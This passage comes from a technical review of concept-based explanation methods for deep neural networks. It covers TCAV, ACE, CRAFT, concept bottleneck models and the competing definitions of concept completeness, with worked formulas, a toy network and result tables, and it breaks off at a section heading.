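# Requirements for the concepts used to explain deep networks

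## What it means to extract a concept, and what has been asked of the result

Concept-based explanation describes what a deep neural network does in terms of properties that people have names for. For example, it might explain that a network classified a photograph as "zebra" because it contains stripes, or a product review as "negative" because it contains a complaint. The network does not store these properties under their names. It computes its output in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Training sets the arithmetic, and nobody decides in advance what any of the numbers should represent. An analyst who wants an explanation in terms of stripes must first work out which numbers, in which layer, correspond to stripes, and whether stripes are a sensible thing to look for. Researchers have proposed many requirements for the concepts extracted this way. The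 requirements overlap only in part, and meeting some makes it harder to meet others.

The approach grew out of dissatisfaction with heatmaps. A heatmap, or saliency map, scores each pixel of an image by its influence on the output, often using the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, and shows the scores as colours laid over the image. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, complain that such maps show "where the model looks but not what it sees". Their example is a picture of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, labels "shovel". The heatmap marks a region of the picture but doesn't show what the model detected there. Their method returns two concepts that help explain the mistake. One is dirt, which is common in the training photographs of shovels, and the other is ski pants, which people wear while they clear snow from a driveway.

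Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, measured how much people learn from heatmaps in a case where the right answer was known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network can classify such pictures by the object or by the caption. To find out which each network used, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had relied on the object. They then showed heatmaps from two of the networks to 50 people and asked how important the object and the caption were. People got the right answer from the heatmaps 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were highly confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones. The experiment is small, but it should have favoured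 heatmaps, because the object and caption are in different parts of the picture and people only needed to know which part mattered to the network.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) repeats the complaint and explains why it matters. When an explanation only highlights an area, readers assume the network is responding to whatever they themselves notice there, which may not be the case. Concept-based methods have to identify what the network is responding to.

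### Layers, heads and concept vectors

To search for concepts, an analyst splits the network at a chosen layer. The network up to and including that layer turns an input x into a list of numbers z(x), called the activations. The rest of the network, called the head g, turns the activations into the output, so f(x) = g(z(x)). If the layer holds d numbers, each input becomes a point in a d-dimensional activation space. The analyst can then study concepts geometrically, for example by checking whether photographs of striped objects lie close together and whether the output changes when a point moves towards them.

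*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as any function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is present, and values in between indicate degrees. Extracting a concept then means finding a function of the activations that gives the same numbers. Both "contains stripes" and "the seventeenth pixel is brighter than the fortieth" satisfy this deliberately broad definition, which leaves open which concepts are worth having.

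Most methods look for a concept as a direction in activation space, represented by a concept vector v. The concept value of an input x is the inner product of z(x) and v, which measures how far the input's activations reach along that direction. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) explain in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that a single neuron, one of the individual numbers in the layer, typically combines many human-interpretable features. A direction that mixes many neurons may therefore track a property better than any one neuron does, although single neurons would be simpler to use. These methods assume that properties correspond to straight directions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, call this a strong assumption, point to the wide range of concepts that researchers have recovered with it, and accept that they may miss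 concepts that a network encodes in some other way.

### Concept vectors from labelled examples

If the analyst already knows which concept to ask about, labelled examples are enough to find its vector. Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To measure how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", the analyst assembles a probe dataset of pictures of striped things and random pictures. The analyst runs the pictures through the network, records the activations at the chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier, the probe, to tell the two sets apart. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary, a flat surface in activation space, and it points to the striped side.

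The next step uses the head. Let g be the score that the head gives to "zebra". For each zebra picture x, the method computes how fast that score rises as the activations move a little way in the direction of stripes. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇g(z(x)) · v. The TCAV score is the share of the class for which it is positive:

TCAV score = (number of inputs x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

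A score of 1 means a small push towards stripes would raise the zebra score of every zebra picture. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a concept with a tiny effect on every picture scores as high as one with a large effect.

Any set of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed the concept "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of an image classifier. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and, more troublingly, "female" for aprons. The concept "arms" scored highest for dumbbells, with only 30 example pictures per concept.

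TCAV was also useful for studying a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The score for one type of aneurysm was fairly high for the mild grade, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones, and the doctor the researchers consulted said she would want it to give the sign less weight.

The weakness of the method is that somebody first has to think of the concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that there is no limit to the possible concepts, that people may not choose the right ones, and that a method that tests only the concepts it is given can discover very little.

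### Concept discovery without labels

Their alternative, ACE, derives the concepts from pictures of one class. It cuts each picture into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, runs it through the network and groups the segments whose activations lie close together. It then removes outlying segments from each group, treats the rest as a concept and uses TCAV to score the concept's importance. Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 50 pictures per class. For police vans, the lettering "Police" mattered but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, which an analyst listing concepts to test might never have included. The ball ranked lower. The researchers looked at 50 of the training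 pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them.

Grouping assigns each segment to exactly one group, even though a segment can show both fur and grass. Non-negative matrix factorisation removes this limit. CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, takes random crops of the pictures that the network assigns to a class, stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix A, and looks for two smaller matrices U and V with no negative entries such that A ≈ UVᵀ. The columns of V are the concept vectors. Each row of U holds the concept values of one crop, so each crop is represented as a sum of concepts in various amounts, with nothing subtracted. For the class "chain saw", the method returned what appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

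Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the discovery methods then in use all solve one problem. Each minimises the reconstruction error, the distance between the original activations A and the activations UVᵀ that one can rebuild from the concept values. They differ in what they forbid. Clustering allows each input a single concept. Principal component analysis, a classical way of finding the directions in which data vary most, requires concept vectors at right angles to each other. Non-negative factorisation bans negative numbers. On the last layer of ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes, they measured these differences:

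| Method | Constraint | Relative reconstruction error | Share of concept values at zero | Instability across subsets of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering (k-means) | one concept per input | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | no negative entries | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| Principal component analysis | vectors at right angles | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |

The method that reconstructs the activations best also produces the concepts that change most when the data change, and it describes every input as a mixture of all the concepts. Fel and colleagues favour non-negative factorisation as a compromise, partly because people in earlier studies found its concepts easy to read. Their choice depends on a judgement about what matters, which the three columns of numbers alone do not determine.

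A fourth method, the sparse autoencoder, fits the same formula. It learns a large dictionary of vectors and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. A small neural network computes the concept values, and a constraint or penalty keeps most of them at zero for any input. Sparse autoencoders are now a common choice for language models, but Squires and Ravikumar point out that two training runs on the same data can produce very different dictionaries.

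*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for language models that divides the procedure into four steps. The user splits the model at a layer and collects activations, fits a concept model to them, attaches a readable label to each concept, and estimates how much each concept contributes to the output. Labelling is needed because the fitted concepts are vectors without names. An analyst or, more recently, another language model looks at the inputs with the highest values for a concept and proposes a word for them. The library offers 15 options for the fitting step.

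### Networks that predict concepts first

TCAV and the discovery methods explain an existing network, whereas a concept bottleneck model is trained to use chosen concepts from the start. In the design of Koh and colleagues (2020), each training example has a class label and a list of yes-or-no concept labels, such as ones for the shape of a bird's beak and the colour of its wings. The network learns to predict the concepts, and the head computes the class from those predictions alone. As Kůr and colleagues describe it, one variant passes probabilities between 0 and 1 to the head, while others pass the raw scores used to compute them. A user can overwrite a concept value and watch the output change. The method requires concept labels for the training data and a network trained for the purpose. It also has a known defect called leakage, in which concept values carry information about the output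 beyond the concept they are named after. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) cites half a dozen papers that criticise bottleneck models for leakage.

### What the analyst has to choose

Lee and colleagues see the central problem as "what concepts to extract and where to extract them from". In practice, this means choosing the layer, the form a concept takes, the concepts themselves and how many to extract. Software can implement any of these options but does not choose among them.

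Researchers first choose a layer, and they usually do so informally. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start at the layer closest to the output and move back until they reach one that the user is happy with. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers and settled on a late one as the best compromise, since earlier layers group pictures by colour and texture and later ones by object. Kim and colleagues had found the same pattern with their probes, which could easily read colours from every layer but objects only from the later ones. Near the output, a classifier tends to merge everything that belongs to one class, so distinct concepts blend into clusters that nobody can interpret. To address this, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which a puzzling concept is strongest and factorises their activations again at an earlier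 layer, which can split the concept into parts that make sense.

A concept can take the form of a single neuron, a direction, a subspace spanned by several directions, or a region of activation space with its own shape. A neuron needs no fitting, but a direction captures properties that the network spreads over many neurons. Lee and colleagues doubt that directions suffice for large models. They report that in large object detectors, the examples of one concept can be scattered at different densities, overlap with those of other concepts, or form separate clusters. A region can represent this structure, which a single direction hides, but the resulting description is harder to read and reason with.

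*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four types of concept in the literature: attributes that people define in advance, clusters that emerge from the data, prototypes (training examples, or parts of them, that a network compares with new inputs), and phrases from a textual description of a class. Attributes defined in advance have names but may have nothing to do with what the network computes, whereas clusters come from the network's activations but may have no name.

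The number of concepts is the least principled choice of all. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) calls for a small number so that explanations stay digestible, and leaves the exact figure to the application. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) allows its model 15 concepts for a dataset with 10 classes and 30 for one with 200. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, use dictionaries far larger than any person would read through. Choosing the number requires a criterion other than reconstruction error, because an extra concept never makes the best achievable reconstruction worse.

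### What researchers have asked for

Since data and software leave so much open, several groups have proposed requirements for a good set of concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want fidelity (the concepts preserve the relevant information in the input), diversity (a few concepts that do not overlap describe each input) and grounding (people understand each concept at once). Ghorbani and colleagues want meaningfulness (which includes different people attaching similar meanings to a concept), coherency (a concept's examples resemble each other and differ from those of other concepts) and importance (the class prediction needs the concept). They describe their list as a starting point and do not claim that it is complete. Yeh and colleagues combine interpretability with completeness, the degree to which the concept values suffice to recover the network's output. Schut and colleagues, who extracted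 chess concepts from the program AlphaZero, call a concept a unit of knowledge, where "knowledge" means that it is useful for solving a task and "unit" means that it is minimal, containing nothing irrelevant. De Santis and colleagues ask for representativity (the concepts capture the key features of the input), completeness (they support the task) and alignment (they correspond to constructs that people understand).

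The lists can be mapped on to one another by asking what each item would have an analyst check.

| List | Do the concepts preserve the input? | Do they suffice for the output? | Does each one matter to the output or task? | Are they few, compact or distinct? | Do people recognise them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | fidelity | – | – | diversity | grounding |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | – | – | importance | coherency | meaningfulness, coherency |
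| Yeh and colleagues | – | completeness | – | interpretability (in part) | interpretability |
| Schut and colleagues | – | – | usefulness | minimality | – |
| De Santis and colleagues | representativity | completeness | – | – | alignment |

No column is full, and items in the same column can still differ once they are written as formulas. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, for example, enforce fidelity by training their model to reconstruct the input from the concept values. *Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) adopts the same three requirements for a model that explains the rating of a beer review through short excerpts from it. Each excerpt is a run of consecutive words, which provides grounding, and a penalty on overlapping excerpts provides much of the diversity. Fidelity, however, now depends mainly on how well the excerpts predict the rating. This differs from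 reconstruction because a sentence about the label on the bottle helps to reconstruct the review but may not help to predict the rating. Antognini and Faltings say that their version of fidelity is only partial, since the model can still rely on a spurious correlation.

Importance and completeness are easy to confuse, and Yeh and colleagues wrote their paper largely to separate them. Ten concepts may all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained, because each score covers only one concept. A high TCAV score also doesn't establish importance as Ghorbani and colleagues define it, which is that the concept's presence is necessary for the correct prediction. They measure importance with TCAV, which detects whether a small push towards the concept raises the class score, and a concept can pass that test without being necessary.

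Both ideas concern the network's output, and neither guarantees faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes. *FACE* (2025) lists faithfulness first among its few requirements and tests it by removing concepts from the activations, most important first, and measuring how quickly accuracy falls. Another test uses a surrogate, a simple function that computes the output from the explanation alone. If its outputs differ from the network's, the explanation has left something out or got something wrong. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask for faithfulness, but in a separate list of requirements for whole explanations, along with explicitness and stability.

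Papers use "few" in at least as many different ways. In the 2018 list, diversity means that few concepts are active on any one input, so a large sparse autoencoder could do well on it even with a hundred thousand concepts in its dictionary. Schut and colleagues apply minimality within the concept, preferring a vector with few non-zero entries. *FACE* calls for low complexity, meaning that a handful of dominant concepts should account for most of a prediction.

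The requirement that people recognise the concepts is the hardest to write as a formula, and the training objectives approach it indirectly. Yeh and colleagues reward concept vectors that lie close to their nearest image patches, and penalise vectors that resemble each other. De Santis and colleagues use one term of their objective for alignment. It keeps concepts close to a simple prior, under which each concept is either on or off and is on with a fixed probability. Because a concept can fit that prior perfectly and still mean nothing to people, they ran a study with 72 participants to find out whether people recognise the results.

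Interpretability is the degree to which people can recognise a concept, agree on it and use it to predict the network's behaviour. Alignment, in the stricter sense, is how closely an extracted concept matches the human concept it is named after. The two can differ. For example, people may agree that a set of pictures shows "wheels" while the vector behind it responds to round dark objects in general.

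Schut and colleagues deliberately leave the last column empty because they were looking for chess knowledge that people do not yet have. Requiring people to recognise each concept would have excluded that knowledge. They asked instead whether a concept can be taught, first to another program and then to four grandmasters.

### A toy network

The disagreements are easier to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that its chosen layer holds three numbers: z1 for stripes, z2 for grass and z3 for a watermark. Each is +1 if the property is present and −1 if it is absent, with equal probability, and the three are independent. The head computes f = 2·z1 + z2, and the network predicts "zebra" if f is positive and the other class if f is negative. The output f can be 3, 1, −1 or −3, and the watermark has no effect on it.

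The set {z1, z2} recovers f exactly, and each of its members has a plain name and responds to one thing. But the set fails representativity, because nobody can rebuild the layer, let alone the picture, without knowing about the watermark. Grass also does not belong in the set under Ghorbani and colleagues' definition of importance. Stripes count double, so the sign of f is always the sign of z1, and adding or removing grass never changes the class.

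{z1} may be better, since it is as small as a set can be and gives the correct class for every input, but it does not determine whether the output is 3 or 1. Whether {z1} is complete therefore depends on whether "the output" means the class or the number, and someone who cares how confident the network is will want the number.

The set {z3} does well on every requirement that concerns people. Watermarks are easy to recognise, different people would choose the same word for them, and pictures with watermarks have something visible in common. A probe would find z3 in the layer with perfect accuracy, and {z3} preserves exactly as much of the layer as {z1} does. But {z3} is worthless as an explanation of this network, because the head ignores z3. A probe's success in finding information in a layer is therefore no evidence that the rest of the network uses that information.

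TCAV handles this case correctly, but it relies on a significance test to do so. The derivative of f is 2 in the direction of stripes, 1 in the direction of grass and 0 in the direction of the watermark. In practice, a probe trained on a finite set of pictures will find a watermark vector tilted slightly towards or away from stripes. The derivative along that vector will be tiny but have the same sign for every input, so the score will jump between 0 and 1 from one run to the next. The significance test is designed to reject concepts whose scores vary in this way. Stripes and grass both score 1, so the scores do not show that stripes have twice the effect, or that only stripes decide the class.

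The last set is the old axes rotated by 45 degrees, u = (z1 + z2)/√2 and v = (z1 − z2)/√2. Since z1 and z2 can be recovered from u and v, and f = (3u + v)/√2, the pair has the same completeness and reconstruction error as {z1, z2}. TCAV gives both u and v a score of 1. But u is positive when a picture has both stripes and grass, zero when it has only one of them, and negative when it has neither, so no short name fits it. This is entanglement, where one concept vector responds to several human concepts at once.

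Many discovery methods favor sparse descriptions to keep concepts apart, but here that makes the problem worse. Exactly one of u and v is zero for every input, whereas z1 and z2 are never zero, so a method that rewards zeros will select the entangled pair. If the network had represented absence as 0 instead of −1, the original pair would have been the sparser one. Principal component analysis cannot distinguish the two pairs, because every direction in this layer has the same variance.

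To single out {z1, z2}, the analyst has to add an assumption, for instance that concepts occur independently. This rules out u and v, because one of them is zero exactly when the other is not. Squires and Ravikumar treat the general question as one of identifiability, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions allow only one set of concepts. Independence holds in the toy network by stipulation, but it would be false in photographs of real zebras, which tend to stand on grass.

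## Completeness: whether the concepts suffice to recover the prediction

In the toy network, knowing about stripes was enough to recover the class but not the output number that determined it. Researchers have written a formula for each of these two readings of completeness, one based on accuracy and the other on the distance between outputs. The two formulas can rank the same sets of concepts in opposite orders.

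### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues proposed the version based on accuracy. They start from m concept vectors v1, …, vm of length 1 in the activation space of the chosen layer. Many image networks compute a separate list of activations for each of several overlapping patches of the picture. One late layer of VGG-16, an older image classifier, has 49 such lists, each covering a square of 164 by 164 pixels. For each patch, the method takes the inner product of the activations with every concept vector, sets any value below a threshold to zero, and rescales the resulting list to length 1. The threshold is there because a small inner product tells the analyst only that the patch is not close to the concept. Joined together, the lists for all the patches form the concept values q(x) of the input x. The completeness score is

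η(v1, …, vm) = ( sup_D P[ y = argmax_k g_k(D(q(x))) ] − a ) / ( P[ y = argmax_k f_k(x) ] − a )

Here x is an input from a validation set and y is its correct label. The network gives class k the probability f_k(x), and argmax_k picks the class with the highest probability, so the first term of the denominator is the network's accuracy. The number a is the accuracy of random guessing. D is a decoder, a function that turns concept values back into activations, and sup_D means that the score uses the best possible decoder. The function g is the network's own head, unchanged. The score is the accuracy above chance that remains when the head receives only activations rebuilt from the concept values, divided by the original network's accuracy above chance. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they support the same accuracy as the full layer.

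Nobody can try every decoder, so Yeh and colleagues train one, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units. They keep the original head instead of training a new classifier directly on the concept values. This takes less compute and makes the score depend on the network under study.

Yeh and colleagues' main example shows why a set of concepts needs its own score. Suppose an input consists of m independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. (For two flips, this is XOR.) The true concepts are the m flips. Someone who knows all of them can always give the output, so η = 1. Someone who knows all but one can only guess, because the missing flip determines whether the number of ones is odd or even, so η = 0. With 100 flips, a set of 99 true concepts therefore scores the same as an empty set. No score that rates concepts one at a time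 could reveal this. Yeh and colleagues also point out that TCAV, which uses only the slope of the output along each concept vector, might miss these concepts altogether.

In the formula, y is the correct label rather than the network's answer, which is odd for a measure of explanation. If a two-class network is 90% accurate, predictions made from a set of concepts could also be 90% accurate, giving the concepts a score of 1, but be wrong on entirely different inputs. Those predictions would then disagree with the network's on 20% of inputs. For this reason, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace y with the network's own output. They argue that if the question is how an applicant's profession affects a model's loan decisions, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan.

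Feng and colleagues also found that the simplest case needs no decoder. With one concept c and one prediction h, both either +1 or −1, the best achievable accuracy is

1/2 + 1/2 · ( |E[h | c = 1]| · P(c = 1) + |E[h | c = −1]| · P(c = −1) )

where E[h | c = 1] is the average prediction among inputs that have the concept. The formula describes someone who guesses the more common class for each value of the concept. In the toy network, stripes give 1. Grass gives 1/2, the same as a coin toss, because half of the pictures with grass are zebras and so are half of those without it.

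They conclude that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, whereas TCAV measures whether it is necessary, meaning present whenever the network predicts the class. The claim about completeness follows directly from the definition. The proof of the claim about TCAV covers a variant that averages the slopes, and it assumes a linear head that assigns the class only to activations pointing almost exactly along its weights, which few real classifiers do.

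### Searching for complete concepts and dividing the credit

A score can also serve as a training objective. Yeh and colleagues freeze the network and adjust the concept vectors and the decoder together to maximise

log g_y(D(q(x))) + λ1 · (average similarity of each concept vector to its K nearest patches) − λ2 · (average similarity between different concept vectors)

The first term is the log-probability that the head assigns to the correct label given the concept values, averaged over the training examples. It replaces accuracy, which has no useful gradient. The other two terms are the paper's proxy for interpretability. K is half the average number of examples per class. The weights λ1 and λ2 control how much these two terms count relative to completeness, and the paper recommends making them as large as possible while completeness stays high, usually above 0.95. In effect, completeness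 is a threshold, and the other terms determine which of the concept sets that meet it is selected.

Once a set has passed, the analyst will want to know how much each member contributes. ConceptSHAP answers this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the winnings of a team among its players:

s_i = sum over all sets S without concept i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i added) − η(S) ]

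The same number is the average rise in the completeness score when concept i is added, taken over all orders of adding the concepts one at a time. In the coin-flip example, the score stays at 0 until the last flip is added, then jumps to 1. Each flip is last in a fraction 1/m of the orders, so its value is 1/m. In the toy network, the value is 1 for stripes and 0 for grass and the watermark, whereas TCAV gave stripes and grass the same score.

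Yeh and colleagues justify the rule as the only one that satisfies four axioms. The values add up to the completeness of the whole set; two concepts that always make the same difference receive the same value; a concept that never makes a difference receives nothing; and the values for a weighted sum of two scores are the weighted sums of the values. Because of the second axiom, if a discovery method returns two copies of the stripes vector, each receives only 1/2. A ConceptSHAP value therefore depends on the other concepts in the set, and a low value can mean either that the concept is unimportant or that another concept duplicates it.

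### Shapes, animals and film reviews

The first test of the method used artificial pictures with known concepts. Each of 15 shapes, such as a cross, appeared in a picture with probability 1/2, in a random colour and place. The network predicted 15 yes-or-no labels, all logical combinations of the first five shapes, with 99.9% accuracy. Yeh and colleagues then used each of several methods to find five concepts, and showed graduate students the ten patches closest to each concept vector. The students picked the shape that the patches had in common. Each of the 20 students judged two methods, and eight students judged each method.

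| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the most common answer (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness-based discovery | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE, on patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, on segments | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The methods differ little in the right-hand column. Students mostly agreed on what ACE's concepts showed, but the concepts often repeated a shape that another concept had already covered. Some clusters found by k-means showed shapes that had no effect on the labels. So agreement among people does not show that a set of concepts is complete. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers knew that five shapes mattered and asked for exactly five concepts, whereas an analyst of a real network would not know how many to ask for.

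The researchers next used photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a classifier with 90% accuracy. The search returned 70 concepts, and 53 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Unlike ACE, the search looks for concepts across all classes at once, so several classes can share a concept. A grass concept, for example, mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. Completeness fell sharply when the researchers dropped the completeness term from the objective, which confirms that the other two terms do not produce it on their own. Ten people then saw four patches from a concept and chose a fifth from three options. They chose correctly 73% of the time for this method's concepts, 60% for those from k-means and 27% for those from principal component analysis. Guessing would give 33%. The test used only three concepts per method, so it is weak evidence for a difference between this method and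 k-means.

In the best-known result, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the concepts keep nearly 39 of the network's 40 points above chance, and accuracy falls to about 89%. The excerpts closest to the first concept contain direct criticism of the film ("wasting my time"), while those closest to the second are more mildly negative, with words such as "not" and "even". The third concept is harder to name, but its excerpts mostly discuss the plot. The fourth covers words such as "excellent" and "perfect".

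To check that the concepts affect the network, the researchers appended five typical excerpts of one concept to every test review. The average score, where 1 is positive, started at 0.52. It dropped to 0.10 with excerpts of the first concept and to 0.36 with the second, and rose to 0.59 and 0.68 with the third and fourth. Random sentences barely changed it (0.50). This test is better evidence than the completeness score alone because it changes the network's input. The second concept has a higher ConceptSHAP value than the first (0.31 against 0.28), although it moves the score much less. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second concept picks up mildly negative reviews that the first misses. The four ConceptSHAP values add up to 0.90, not the 0.97 that the first axiom requires, possibly because the researchers estimate them by regression instead of computing them exactly.

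A score of 0.97 is also easier to reach in this task than in one with more classes, because the network chooses between only two, and a single well-chosen number could encode that choice. With 50 animals or 1,000 kinds of object, the concepts would have to carry much more information.

### Completeness as an error in the output

Many discovery methods minimise reconstruction error, but this does not obviously make the concepts complete. In an appendix, Yeh and colleagues proved that principal component analysis maximises a squared-error version of their completeness score if the head preserves all distances between activations and the network classifies every validation example with full confidence. They called these assumptions "extremely stringent" and warned that in a real network a small reconstruction error could grow into a large error at the output.

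In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues proved a relation that needs much less. An encoder E computes the concept values from the activations and a decoder D rebuilds the activations from the concept values. To measure how far apart two functions are, they take the squared distance between their values on each input, average it over the inputs and take the square root. This gives three errors:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the activations z(x) and the rebuilt activations D(E(z(x))).
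- The fidelity error is the distance between the output f(x) and g(D(E(z(x)))), the output that the head produces from the rebuilt activations.
- The completeness error is the distance between f(x) and r(E(z(x))), where r is the best possible function of the concept values.

The result is a chain of two inequalities:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the concept values and then applying the head is itself a function of the concept values, and the best such function does at least as well. The second uses the fact that L is a Lipschitz constant of the head, so if two sets of activations lie a distance t apart, the resulting outputs lie at most L · t apart. Applying this bound to the original and rebuilt activations of each input, then squaring, averaging and taking the root, gives the inequality.

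If the reconstruction is exact, the concepts are complete regardless of L. A complete set can still reconstruct the layer badly if the layer contains a lot of information that the head ignores. Minimising reconstruction error therefore lowers an upper bound on incompleteness, but most of the reduction in error may come from capturing information that doesn't affect the output.

This definition differs from the older accuracy-based score in three ways. It compares the concepts with the network's outputs rather than the correct labels. It counts every change in the output, including changes that don't change the predicted class. It also allows any function of the concept values, whereas the accuracy-based score requires the information to pass through the original head.

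### How loose the bounds are

Kůr and colleagues measured the gap on ResNet-50 with 25,000 ImageNet photographs, half for fitting and half for testing. They split the network in two places, just before the final layer and after the last block of convolutions, where there are still separate activations for 49 locations in the picture. At both places the head is linear apart from a constant, so L has an exact formula. Splitting the network earlier makes the head nonlinear and L harder to obtain. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts with five methods, including principal component analysis, clustering and a sparse autoencoder.

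Before the final layer, the fidelity error was between 25% and 27% of the bound. At the earlier split it was between 9% and 11%. The bound is loose mostly because L describes the head's most sensitive direction, while the reconstruction errors spread over many directions that the head barely responds to. At the earlier split, errors at different locations also partly cancel when the head averages over the image.

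The bound is a poor guarantee because it overstates the error by a factor of four to ten. But this ratio hardly varied with the method or the number of concepts. Within one of these layers, a method with half the reconstruction error will therefore have roughly half the fidelity error, so reconstruction error, which is easier to measure, is a decent guide to fidelity error. The experiment is not evidence that this holds at layers with nonlinear heads.

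The first inequality is harder to test because nobody can search all functions of the concept values. The researchers trained replacements for the decoded head, and the best of them reduced the error by at most 9%. This suggests that when these concepts fail to recover the output, the information is mostly missing from the concept values, although a function their training runs missed could still do better.

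### Whether the contributions add up

Explanations often present a prediction as a sum of contributions from concepts, such as stripes and grass. A set of concepts can be complete without meeting this separate requirement. Kůr and colleagues examine three common ways of assigning a contribution to a concept. Insertion starts with all concept values at zero and measures how the output changes when one concept is set to its actual value. Occlusion starts with all concepts at their actual values and measures the change when one is set to zero. The third rule multiplies the concept's value by the slope of the output with respect to that value.

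Concept contributions can fail to sum to the change in output even when the concepts determine the output perfectly. For example, the XOR of two concepts is 0 when both are absent and 0 when both are present, so going from neither concept to both does not change the output. Insertion nevertheless gives each concept a contribution of +1, for a total of 2, and occlusion gives each a contribution of −1, for a total of −2.

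If the decoder and the head together compute a weighted sum plus a constant, the three rules agree and the contributions add up exactly to the output from the rebuilt activations. That output still differs from the network's real output by the fidelity error. On ResNet-50, the contributions from the four methods with linear decoders added up to within 0.00002 of the output from the rebuilt activations, but that output differed from the network's score for the predicted class by about 6.

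For a nonlinear decoder, Kůr and colleagues prove a bound on how far the contributions can miss their total, and this bound grows with the curvature of the function from concept values to output. In the experiment, the bound was between about 1,700 and 2,700, while the largest actual error was 4.5, so it was too loose to be useful.

### The toy network with stripes alone

In the toy network, f = 2·z1 + z2. Suppose we keep only z1 and the decoder fills the other two places with their average, 0. The rebuilt activations are then (z1, 0, 0). The missing z2 and z3 each have size 1, so the reconstruction error is √(1 + 1) = √2. The head's weights are (2, 1, 0), and L is the length of this vector, √5. The bound is √2 · √5 = √10, or about 3.16. The head computes 2·z1 from the rebuilt activations, which differs from f by z2, so the fidelity error is 1. No function of z1 can do better, because z1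 carries no information about z2, so the completeness error is also 1. But stripes alone determine the predicted class, so the accuracy-based score is exactly 1 if the correct labels are the classes that the network predicts.

The table gives the same quantities for other sets. The direction u = (z1 + z2)/√2 is the entangled concept from the rotated pair, and o = (2·z1 + z2)/√5 is the direction of the head's weights.

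| Concepts kept | Accuracy-based score | Completeness error | Fidelity error | L · reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 (stripes) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.16 |
| z2 (grass) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.16 |
| z3 (watermark) | 0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| u (stripes and grass mixed) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.16 |
| o (the output itself) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| z1 and z2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.24 |
| the whole layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

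The two definitions of completeness rank stripes and u in opposite orders. By accuracy, stripes are perfect and u is halfway between perfect and guessing, because u is zero whenever a picture has only one of the two properties, and such pictures occur in both classes. By distance between outputs, u is better, because it recovers the extreme outputs 3 and −3 exactly and is never off by more than 1, whereas stripes are always off by 1. Both definitions are valid, but readers can't compare completeness across papers unless each paper says which definition it uses.

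Reconstruction error doesn't help choose among single directions here. All five have the same bound, including the watermark, which has no effect on the output, and o, which determines it. On ResNet-50 the two errors moved together across methods, but all those methods searched for directions in which real activations vary a lot. In the toy layer, activations vary equally in every direction.

### Exact completeness by adding a residual

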